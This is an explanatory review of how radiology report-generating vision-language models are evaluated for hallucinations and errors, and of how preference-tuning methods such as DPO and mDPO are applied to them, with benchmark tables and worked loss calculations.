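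*RadMatch* pairs findings that concern the same thing, so "no pulmonary edema" against "moderate pulmonary edema" counts as one contradiction rather than a missed finding plus an invented one. It also keeps normal findings that answer the doctor's question. If the doctor ordered a scan to look for a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), leaving "no pulmonary embolism" out of the draft is a critical error. CRIMSON would miss this error because it discards normal findings.

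### How closely the measures agree with radiologists

Researchers usually test error measures on ReXVal, a set of 200 pairs of chest X-ray reports in which six radiologists counted the errors. They calculate agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a measure ranks the reports in the same order as the radiologists and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The last column of the table shows results on RadJudge, a set of 30 ranking tests that the CRIMSON team wrote with three radiologists.

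| Measure | Agreement on ReXVal | RadJudge tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 0.18 to 0.46* | 8 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | 4 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 6 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 2 |
| RadGraph | 0.57 | 5 |
| GREEN score | 0.63 | 10 |
| CRIMSON score | 0.65 | 30 |
| GREEN, error count only | 0.79 | – |
| RadMatch, error count | 0.79 | – |
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | – |

\*Range over four groups of 50 pairs, for significant errors only.

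Most of the ReXVal figures come from Ostmeier and colleagues, who give 0.47 for RadGraph in their text but 0.57 in their results table. ROUGE-L does better than the example above suggests, probably because reports with similar wording also tend to share findings. But it failed all three RadJudge tests on location errors, as did BLEU, CheXbert and RadGraph, while GREEN passed all three. A metric can therefore have a decent average correlation and still miss one dangerous type of error entirely. CRIMSON's perfect result on RadJudge is weaker evidence because the same team designed both.

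ReXVal may also overstate how well the measures agree with radiologists, because its comparison reports come from a collection of existing reports, not from a model. RadEvalExpert, another test set, has 624 reports written by three models. On these, RadMatch's agreement with radiologists was 0.52, more than twice that of the best earlier measure tested. Many published scores for report generators therefore come from measures that agree only weakly with radiologists' judgments of model-written reports.

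Using a stronger language model as the judge doesn't seem to help much. RadMatch scored between 0.79 and 0.82 on ReXVal with six of the eight models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Asking the judge for the number of significant errors, without RadMatch's separate steps, worked about as well (0.81), but the separate steps let a radiologist check each decision. When three radiologists did so for 60 studies, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors but agreed with only 75 of the 100 that RadMatch had called significant.

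*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that most LLM judges overcounted errors in reports with fewer than six and undercounted them in reports with more, which makes bad reports look closer to good ones. In reports with planted errors, the judges caught most of the invented findings but undercounted omitted findings when there was more than one, so automatic scores probably understate omissions.

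### What a reference report cannot settle

Even radiologists who compare the same two reports disagree about which errors matter. In the RadMatch study, pairs of radiologists reviewed 300 altered CT reports. Their agreement was 0.69 on the total number of errors but only 0.40 on the number of significant ones. They rated 29% of the errors they found as significant, although every planted error was meant to be significant.

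The reference report can also be incomplete. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, studied 478 emergency patients in Seoul who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. CT showed a pleural effusion in 202 of them, but the radiologists' X-ray reports mentioned only 87 of these. If a model had correctly reported any of the other 115, every measure described above would have counted that finding as unsupported.

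Some of those effusions were probably invisible on an X-ray, but many were visible, because AIRead, a commercial model, detected 138 of the 202 from the same X-rays. It also reported effusions in 8.0% of the patients who had none on CT, compared with 2.5% for the radiologists. A comparison with the radiologist's report alone can't show which of AIRead's additional detections are correct and which are false alarms.

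### Benchmarks for hallucination

Some benchmarks include questions designed to provoke hallucinations. *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) introduced an early one, Med-HallMark. It has 2,871 ordinary questions, 1,350 questions with an opening phrase meant to weaken the model's confidence, 1,320 counterfactual questions and 1,800 requests to describe an image.

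Its MediHall score grades each answer by the severity of the mistake. An invented disease on a normal image is "catastrophic" and scores 0. Other wrong diagnoses usually score 0.2, a wrong size or location 0.4, a mistake that the prompt induced 0.6, a minor mistake such as the wrong type of scan 0.8, and a correct answer 1. A report's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

This average can hide severe errors. A ten-sentence report with one catastrophic sentence and nine correct ones scores 0.9, the same as a report with five minor mistakes and five correct sentences. The scores are still more informative than word overlap. In the original tests, InstructBLIP-13B, an early general-purpose VLM, scored 0.58 on the medical questions, compared with 0.51 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, even though InstructBLIP's ROUGE-L score was less than a third of LLaVA's.

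Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MedVH*, built six tasks around chest X-rays:

- The model answers a yes/no question about whether an abnormality is present.
- The model has to notice that the image doesn't belong with the question.
- The model has to choose "None of the above" when every other option is wrong.
- The model has to recognize that a question describes a feature the image doesn't show.
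- The model has to justify or reject a suggested answer that is wrong.
- The model writes a report, and the score is the share of the diseases it mentions that aren't in the image.

For most of the tasks, the team also measures accuracy on normal versions of the questions. It combines the two accuracies in a harmonic mean, so a model with 90% on one and 10% on the other scores 18%. This prevents a model from doing well by rejecting everything. The report task has no such protection, so a model that mentions one obvious disease and misses three others gets a perfect score.

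The MedVH results are for models from 2023 and 2024. CheXagent, the chest X-ray specialist, did best on ordinary questions but was easily misled. GPT-4V was the hardest to mislead, although it was less accurate about X-rays.

*MedHEval* (2025) contains 15,976 open and closed questions. It sorts hallucinations by cause: misreading the image, lacking medical knowledge, or failing to fit the answer to the context. It also tests methods for reducing hallucinations, which may help with one cause but not another.

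*Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) is a much less demanding test. The model sees an image with two captions that differ in one medical term, such as "left" or the name of an organ, and must choose the correct one. The researchers swapped the terms at random, so many of the wrong captions make no medical sense. Four medical models, including LLaVA-Med, still scored below the accuracy the researchers expected on the 65,464 pairs.

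### Errors in draft reports

An audit published by the RadMatch team in September 2026 compared drafts from ten chest X-ray models and 13 CT models with a fixed template. The template reports every patient as normal, so it misses every abnormality but never reports a false one.

On MIMIC-CXR, the best model, CheXagent-2, made 2.08 significant errors per report, compared with 2.53 for the template. Only three of the ten models beat the template, and no model correctly reported more than 49% of the significant findings. On IU-Xray, where most patients are healthy, the best model made 0.37 errors and the template 0.38.

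CT models did worse, making significantly more errors than the template in 38 of 41 tests because they added more unsupported findings than they correctly reported. Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, reported a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) in 86% of the patients whose reference report described a prostate. These hysterectomies must come from the wording of the training reports, because they can't be findings the radiologists overlooked.

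Some other errors in the audit may be correct findings that the reference left out, and RadMatch tends to overrate significance. A second radiologist's report would also differ from the reference, so even an excellent model wouldn't score zero. The comparison with the template is more robust because both are scored against the same reference reports. On two of the four CT datasets, even the model closest to the template would match it only if 43% to 69% of the model's unsupported findings did not count as errors.

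For their main comparison, Lim and colleagues used ratings from three chest radiologists instead of automatic scores. The raters judged reports from five models and from the hospital's own radiologists without knowing who or what had written them. The last column of the table shows how often a report mentioned a lung opacity (a hazy or dense area) in patients whose CT showed none.

| Report from | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss | Usable with minor edits at most | Statement that no single X-ray could support | Lung opacity reported, none on CT |
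|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 29.4% |
| MedGemma (4B) | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 52.5% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 17.2% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| Lingshu (7B) | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 10.9% |

The fourth column, which the paper calls "hallucination", covers only information that a single frontal X-ray can't contain, such as a measurement or a comparison with an earlier scan. It doesn't include invented opacities, so AIRead's 0.3% is compatible with the 29.4% in the last column and isn't a general hallucination rate.

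AIRead's overall result is impressive, with some qualifications. Two senior authors hold shares in its developer, Soombit.ai, although an author with no ties to the company did the analysis. The radiologists' reports were very short, with a median of five words, as is usual in Korea, and many came from trainees. The raters often disagreed. Their agreement on which reports had an unacceptable, significant miss was 0.39, and only 0.07 for AIRead's reports, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. AIRead's 5.3% seems to come mostly from one rater's objections, which the others didn't share.

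Averages also hide errors on rare emergencies. Nine patients had a pneumothorax on CT. AIRead and the radiologists each reported seven, MedGemma reported two, and Lingshu reported none.

### Errors in diagnosis

General-purpose models make many more errors when they have to name a diagnosis from an image. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov et al., 2026) tested seven systems between December 2024 and March 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and LLaVA-Med. Each system gave the most likely diagnosis for 180 hospital cases, once from a single image that clearly showed the problem and once with the patient's age, sex and symptoms added.

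| | Correct diagnosis | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 17.3% | 73.9% |
| CT | 20.7% | 71.7% |
| MRI | 13.9% | 78.3% |
| Without clinical context | 10.6% | 81.4% |
| With clinical context | 24.0% | 67.4% |

A hallucination here means an invented finding, or a mistake about the type of scan or the part of the body, and nearly all were invented findings. (The paper also gives 83.5% for answers without context, but its count, 1,026 of 1,260, comes to 81.4%.) Gemini 2.0 did best, with 29.2% correct diagnoses and hallucinations in 51.7% of its answers. Radiologists judged 95.6% of the findings it described to be plausible for the diagnosis it gave, whether or not they were in the image, so a reader without the image would have had little reason to doubt them.

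The same kind of model scores much higher on standard VQA benchmarks, some of which it can partly answer without the image. *ClinFusion* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 73.4% on VQA-RAD, 79.4% on SLAKE and 54.0% on PathVQA. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.0%, 80.3% and 60.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63.6%, 72.6% and 51.7%. The benchmark questions often name the finding or need only a yes or no, whereas von der Stück and colleagues offered no answer options.

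Newer models still have trouble finding abnormalities on their own. *ABRA* (2026) has AI agents operate a radiology image viewer. When the benchmark supplied the findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 on marking them in the viewer. They scored 0.02 and 0.03 when they had to find the abnormalities first. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on that task, at 0.25.

Models do much better when a radiologist has already read the images. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), ten frontier models worked from hospital records that included radiology reports. On the 195 cases for which every model gave a diagnosis, their scores were similar to the hospital ward's.

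*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven more recent systems on 32 real cases, mostly in orthopedics, each chosen for a feature expected to mislead a model. Of the 224 graded answers, 47 (21%) passed. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed 5 of the 32 cases, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 7 each, and the best systems passed 8. These differences are too small to rank the systems, because with only 32 cases the 95% interval for a system with 8 passes runs from 13% to 42%.

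The pass rate also doesn't apply to ordinary patients, because the team chose difficult cases. Sharma, an orthopedic surgeon, led the selection and the first round of grading, and 19 other physicians reviewed the grades. Another author is from FutrBridge, the contact for AI companies that want to test their models on the 28 unpublished cases. The most useful result is probably that the systems failed in similar ways. All seven failed 11 of the cases, and all seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray, so asking a second chatbot is a poor way to check the first.

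None of these evaluations tests how well GPT-6 Astra reads images. Gurram's test with erased lesions covers that generation of models, but it measures one type of error on edited images, so its rates can't be converted into errors per report.

### Same image, different prompt

These rates also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 images for each of four diseases, using several versions of the same question. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma got 56% of the chest X-rays right when the options were "A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia", and 75% with the order reversed.

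Half of the X-rays showed pneumonia, so we can work out what changed from the published scores. MedGemma detected 6 of the 50 pneumonias with the first order of answer options and 25 with the second, with no false alarms either time. It seems to have favoured option B. A hospital that tested only one of these prompts would have badly misjudged how many pneumonias the model can detect.

Results also depended on whether the prompt asked for a one-word answer. Averaged over the four diseases, MedGemma failed to give a clear answer about 1% of the time with that instruction and 38% of the time without it. For LLaVA, a general-purpose model, the rate rose from 0% to 72% when the instruction was removed. LLaVA-Med got exactly 50% of the pneumonia questions right with every one-word prompt, because it gave the same answer for every X-ray. These are small, older models, and they were tested on only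 100 images per disease.

ClinEdge suggests that larger systems have a related problem. Six of its scenarios appear twice, once as multiple choice and once as an open question, with the same patient and images. In 16 of the 42 pairs of answers, one answer passed and the other failed. Neither format was consistently easier. Each system answered each version only once, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

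## How does preference tuning work on images and text?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on good reports only, whereas preference tuning also uses bad ones. Researchers developed preference tuning for text-only chatbots. Its weakness with images is that a model can often learn which report is better without using the image.

### What SFT leaves out

SFT computes its loss on reference reports, never on wrong ones. Suppose the reference is "There is a small left pleural effusion" and a wrong version has "right" in place of "left". The two sentences are otherwise identical, so training on the correct one can also make the wrong one more probable. The numbers below are invented.

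| | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the shared words | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probability of "left" at its place | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "right" at that place | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Correct sentence | 0.050 | 0.180 |
| Wrong sentence | 0.040 | 0.105 |

SFT slightly lowers the probability of "right", because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1. But it raises the probabilities of the shared words enough that the wrong sentence ends up over twice as probable as before.

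In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small language model only on the preferred responses from a set of dialogues. The probability of the rejected responses also rose, sometimes above that of the preferred ones. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found the same in a 70-billion-parameter model trained on correct solutions to math problems.

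The rise isn't harmful in itself, because the odds of the correct sentence over the wrong one still improve in the table, from 1.25 to 1.71. But most of the training went into words that the two sentences share.

### From human feedback to DPO

The older way to learn from comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its usual stages. After SFT, the model writes two responses to each prompt and people mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write higher-scoring responses.

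The reward model relies on a simple assumption about how scores relate to choices, called the Bradley–Terry model. If *x* is the input, *y<sub>c</sub>* the chosen response, *y<sub>r</sub>* the rejected one and *r* the score, then

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

With equal scores, people choose either response half the time. With a one-point lead, they choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time.

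The reinforcement learning stage looks for the model π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, a frozen copy of the model after SFT. This penalty matters because the reward model is only accurate for text similar to its training data. The procedure works, but it involves training several networks and generating new responses throughout training. Newer forms of it, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), are still used.

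Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same goal without a reward model. Its starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the reward. *Z(x)* rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible report, so the formula is of little direct use. But it can be solved for the reward:

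$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same input. Both contain the same β log *Z(x)*, so it cancels. Substituting what remains, with the model in training (π<sub>θ</sub>) in place of the ideal one, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

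Each fraction compares a response's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the reference model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the loss falls when the chosen response's fraction rises relative to the rejected one's. DPO therefore needs only a fixed set of response pairs and a training loop much like SFT's.

Beta controls how far the model moves from the reference. In the exact solution, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of the better report over the worse one by *e*<sup>1/β</sup>. This factor is about 7 when beta is 0.5 and about 22,000 when beta is 0.1, so a smaller beta allows much larger changes. Hein and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 when they applied DPO to chest X-ray models. The best value was 0.05 for CheXagent and 0.1 for its successor, CheXagent-2.

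### A worked example

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. The table shows two ways training might change the probabilities of a pair of reports, with beta set to 0.1. The margin is the quantity inside the brackets of the loss.

| | Change in log-probability, chosen report | Change in log-probability, rejected report | Margin | Loss |
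|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | +2 (7.4 times as likely) | −3 (1/20 as likely) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Outcome B | −1 (about 1/3 as likely) | −6 (1/400 as likely) | 0.5 | 0.474 |

In outcome A, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss drops to 0.474. This is the intended result.

The size of each training step depends on the margin too. DPO weights each pair by 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.50 at the start of training, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.62 at a margin of −0.5, so pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

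Outcome B has the same loss as outcome A, because 0.1 × (−1 − (−6)) is also 0.5, but the correct report is now only about a third as likely as before. The DPO loss depends on the gap between the two reports, and a model can widen that gap while both reports become less likely.

### When the correct report becomes less likely

If the preferred and rejected reports both lose probability, other reports must gain it. This is harmless if those reports reword the correct one, but Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the outputs that gain probability can also mean the opposite. They trained small language models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most.

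They also found the effect at a larger scale. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

A formula in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) helps explain when this happens. To a first approximation, one DPO step on a single pair changes the chosen report's probability in proportion to

$$\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r$$

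Here *g<sub>c</sub>* is the gradient of the chosen report's log-probability, which is the direction of parameter change that raises that log-probability fastest, and *g<sub>r</sub>* is the same for the rejected report. If the two reports have nothing in common, the second term is near zero and the chosen report becomes more likely. If the gradients point in similar directions, lowering the rejected report's log-probability also lowers the chosen report's. For example, if *g<sub>c</sub>* has length 1, *g<sub>r</sub>* has length 2 and their cosine similarity is 0.8, the result is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the chosen report becomes less likely.

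This is a concern in radiology, where a good and a bad report may differ by one word. Razin and colleagues could identify the risky pairs using a similarity score, derived from their theory and computed from the model's internal vectors. Measures based on the words themselves did not work, so counting shared words isn't a good way to find these pairs.

When the two reports in a preference pair open with the same words, those words have the same probability in both and cancel out of the DPO loss. The opening could become much less likely without any change in the loss.

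A common remedy is to add a term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen report. This is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which is the ordinary SFT loss under another name:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

|*y<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of tokens in the chosen report, and α sets the weight of the term. For a report of 60 tokens and α = 1, the combined loss is 0.05 lower for outcome A than for outcome B, so the two no longer tie.

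Pang and colleagues tested the NLL term on the math problems. With plain DPO, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell during training, and the model reached 61.8% accuracy. With the NLL term added, the log-probability rose, and the model trained on the same pairs reached 73.1%. SFT on the correct solutions alone gave 65.2%. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports that DPO with the NLL term beat plain DPO in that project.

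But adding an SFT term isn't a complete fix. In the refusal experiment, removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores worked better. Results for medical models are mixed. Kim and colleagues trained two models on pairs in which the rejected answer contained planted errors. For LLaVA-Med, adding the NLL term raised the completeness of chest X-ray reports from 11.0 to 13.1 out of 100 and VQA accuracy from 41.3% to 42.0%. For HuatuoGPT-Vision, completeness stayed at about 22 and VQA accuracy fell from 53.2% to 51.7%.

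### Adding the image

To use DPO with a vision-language model, the input *x* becomes an image *m* and an instruction *q*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}_m} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid m, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid m, q)}\right)$$

The same image appears in all four probabilities, and only the text differs between the chosen and rejected sides. The model can therefore lower the loss just by learning any pattern in the text that separates good reports from bad ones.

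Suppose a set of pairs contrasts "No pneumothorax" with "Small pneumothorax", and the first is correct in 90% of them. A model that always favors "No pneumothorax" by the right amount can lower its average loss from 0.693 to 0.325 while ignoring every X-ray. If each version were correct half the time, the model would have to use the image to get below 0.693. Real datasets are seldom balanced for every finding, and chosen and rejected reports may also differ in length or style.

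In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how much images contribute to preference tuning. They used DPO to train Bunny, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs about photographs, then repeated the training without the images. On a hallucination benchmark, the version trained without images did about as well as the version trained with them, or slightly better. The model had learned little or nothing from the images in these pairs.

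Their solution is a second loss, conditional preference optimization (CoPO). It keeps the text fixed and changes the image. With *m̃* for a degraded copy of the image, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid m, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid \tilde{m}, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid \tilde{m}, q)}\right)$$

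Suppose training raises the log-probability of the correct report by 2 when the model sees the real image. If the model has learned only that such reports are usually right, the log-probability also rises by 2 with the degraded image. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 − 2) = 0, and the loss stays at 0.693. The loss falls only when the log-probability rises more with the real image than with the degraded one.

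CoPO doesn't use incorrect reports, so it can't teach a model to prefer "left" over "right" when a finding is on the left. In principle, a model could also lower the loss by detecting that an image has been damaged, without learning what the finding looks like. CoPO also lowers the probability of the whole report given the degraded image, including statements the image still supports, such as "Heart size is normal" when the damage hides a nodule but leaves the heart visible.

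Wang and colleagues therefore add the two losses together, along with a third that serves the same purpose as the NLL term. They call the sum mDPO. The third loss is an "anchor" for the chosen report:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AncPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid m, q)} - \delta\right)$$

At the default δ of 0, it is 0.598 for outcome A in the worked example and 0.744 for outcome B, so it favors the outcome where the correct report has become more likely.

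The table shows the results for Bunny. The first two columns of figures give the share of responses with a hallucination on two benchmarks, and the last column gives the share of real objects the model mentioned on a third benchmark.

| Training | MMHalBench, hallucinations | Object HalBench, hallucinations | AMBER, real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| DPO | 56% | 44.3% | 74.1% |
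| mDPO without CoPO | 53% | 40.3% | – |
| mDPO without the anchor | 48% | 34.3% | – |
| mDPO | 42% | 27.0% | 67.4% |

CoPO accounts for more of the improvement than the anchor does. The largest gain was on questions with a false premise, such as those that mention something the photograph doesn't show. The average score on these questions rose from 1.50 out of 6 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. Clinical questions that name an absent finding pose a similar problem.

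The last column is less encouraging, because some of the drop in hallucinations may have come from describing less. Wang and colleagues call the loss of coverage minor, which seems fair for photographs, but in a radiology report it could mean more missed findings. The benefit was also smaller for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the hallucination rate on MMHalBench fell from 57% to 54%.

### Choosing the degraded image

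CoPO's effectiveness depends on how the image is degraded. When the degraded image was an unrelated photograph, 40.7% of Bunny's responses on Object HalBench contained a hallucination. Using a random crop of 20–50% of the original lowered this to 33.7%, and a crop of 0–20% lowered it to 27.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns little from an unrelated photograph because it is too easy to tell apart from the right one.

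Random crops are poorly suited to X-rays because the finding may be tiny and the crop may miss it. Kim and colleagues tried two alternatives, using CoPO on its own. One adds noise to the whole image, and the other adds it only to the relevant region, an idea from the medical method MMedPO. Noise in the relevant region gave higher VQA accuracy for LLaVA-Med (41.0% against 40.0%) and HuatuoGPT-Vision (52.4% against 49.6%). Noise over the whole image gave slightly more complete chest X-ray reports for both models.

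In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) go further by reversing the preference when noise hides the lesion, so that the incorrect answer becomes the chosen one. This penalizes a model for giving the right answer without evidence. Their method also restricts the loss to the words that differ. Reversing the preference makes sense if the incorrect answer is "No lesion", because the altered image seems to show no lesion. If the two answers are "left" and "right", the altered image supports neither, and it would be better to teach the model to say so.

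The same team compared DPO with mDPO on two models, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and the newer, general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B. Scores are out of 100. Closed questions have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.

| Model | Training | GREEN, IU-Xray reports | SLAKE, open questions | SLAKE, closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | DPO | 71.7 | 55.4 | 79.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | mDPO | 73.2 | 56.1 | 73.6 |
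| Qwen3-VL | DPO | 71.1 | 50.8 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | mDPO | 71.7 | 56.2 | 77.2 |

For both models, mDPO did better on reports and open questions but lost more than five points on closed questions. The large gains that Wang and colleagues saw on photographs don't appear here, possibly because a model that stops guessing from the text can lose points on questions where the guess was usually right.

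### Other versions of the loss

Hein and colleagues compared four of the many alternatives to DPO on CheXagent: length-controlled DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). Training time is relative to DPO. The last column gives the average report length when the team chose each method's settings by GREEN score. Before preference tuning, CheXagent's reports averaged 56 words.

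| Method | Difference from DPO | Needs pairs | Needs a reference model | Training time | Words per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 140 |
| Length-controlled DPO | Adjusts the margin for the difference in length | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 112 |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap between the reports | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 100 |
| KTO | Judges each report separately as good or bad | No | Yes | 2.2 | 71 |
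| ORPO | Adds a penalty for the rejected report to SFT | Yes | No | 0.7 | 63 |

Length-controlled DPO adds α(|*y<sub>c</sub>*| − |*y<sub>r</sub>*|) to the margin. If α is 0.01 and the chosen report is 20 tokens longer, the margin starts at 0.2 instead of 0. The pair then has less weight in training, so the model learns less from the difference in length.

IPO replaces the DPO loss with the squared difference between the gap in log-probability changes and a target of 1/(2τ), where τ is a setting. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, which can lead to overfitting. With IPO and τ = 0.1, the target is 5, which is the gap in the worked example. Training on that pair would therefore stop at either outcome A or outcome B, so IPO doesn't prevent the correct report from becoming less likely.

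KTO needs only a good or bad label for each report. It raises the reward of good reports above a baseline and lowers that of bad ones. *KTO* (2024) reports results that match or exceed those of pair-based methods. In a hospital, these labels are easier to collect than preference pairs because a radiologist provides one by accepting or rejecting a single draft.

ORPO adds its penalty during SFT, so it needs no separate stage and no second copy of the model in memory. The penalty compares the odds of the two reports, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and *p* is the average probability per token. When Hein and colleagues trained CheXagent with ORPO, the model produced a special token in unexpected places with every setting they tried, which crashed their evaluation software until they worked around it.

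DPO made the reports two and a half times as long, mostly by repeating findings in the same or similar words. Length control helped only a little in that run because the team chose settings by GREEN score, which led to a weak one (α = 0.001). When the team instead used a version of GREEN that penalizes extra length, reports averaged 69 words with DPO and 54 with length-controlled DPO. Much of the extra length therefore came from how the team chose the settings, not from the loss alone.

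The choice of loss made a modest difference to accuracy. When BERTScore was used to pick the better report in each pair, the five methods' average CheXbert scores ranged from 53.0 to 54.6. When GREEN was used, they ranged from 48.1 to 51.7, and every method scored 1.6 to 4.9 points lower than with BERTScore. These are single training runs, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

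## Where do the preferences come from?

DPO learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Radiologists' time is too expensive for this work, though they would be the obvious choice. To train one model, Hein and colleagues generated four draft reports for each of 80,000 chest X-ray examples. At one minute per draft, a single radiologist would need more than 5,300 hours to grade them, or about three years of full-time work. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) built pairs for 10,000 images in 5.9 hours of computing.

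Most teams create preference pairs synthetically, usually using existing radiologist reports. On-policy pairs come from the model's own outputs, so they contain mistakes the model actually makes. Off-policy pairs use text from other sources. They make it easier to target a particular error, but the model might never have made that error.

### Editing out one type of error

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from inventing comparisons with earlier scans. They believe they were the first to use DPO on a medical VLM.

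Models learn to compare scans with earlier ones from the reports of radiologists, who do this routinely. When a training report contains "Cardiac size is unchanged", a model that receives only the current image can't check the claim, but next-word training still rewards it for writing such sentences about as often as radiologists do. These sentences can also leave out information, since an "unchanged" heart may be normal or enlarged.

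The preference pairs came from 20,000 MIMIC-CXR reports containing the letters "compar". GPT-4 edited each report line by line. It kept lines without a comparison, deleted lines that contained only a comparison, and rewrote mixed lines, so "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". The edited report was the chosen response and the original was the rejected one. This produced 19,806 usable pairs.

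Most lines are the same in both reports, so the team also tried giving those lines less weight. In the DPO loss, they replaced the log-probability of a report with

$$\sum_{\text{edited lines}} \log \pi(\text{line}) + \gamma \sum_{\text{unchanged lines}} \log \pi(\text{line})$$

With γ = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and with γ = 0 the unchanged lines don't count. The table's RadGraph scores use test reports that GPT-4 edited in the same way, and the last column gives the judgments of radiologists and a radiology resident on 33 cases.

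| Training | Lines with a comparison, per report | Reports with a comparison | RadGraph F1 | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.34 | 51.6% | 0.192 | 64% |
| SFT on the edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 0.252 | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27.4% | 0.193 | 64% |
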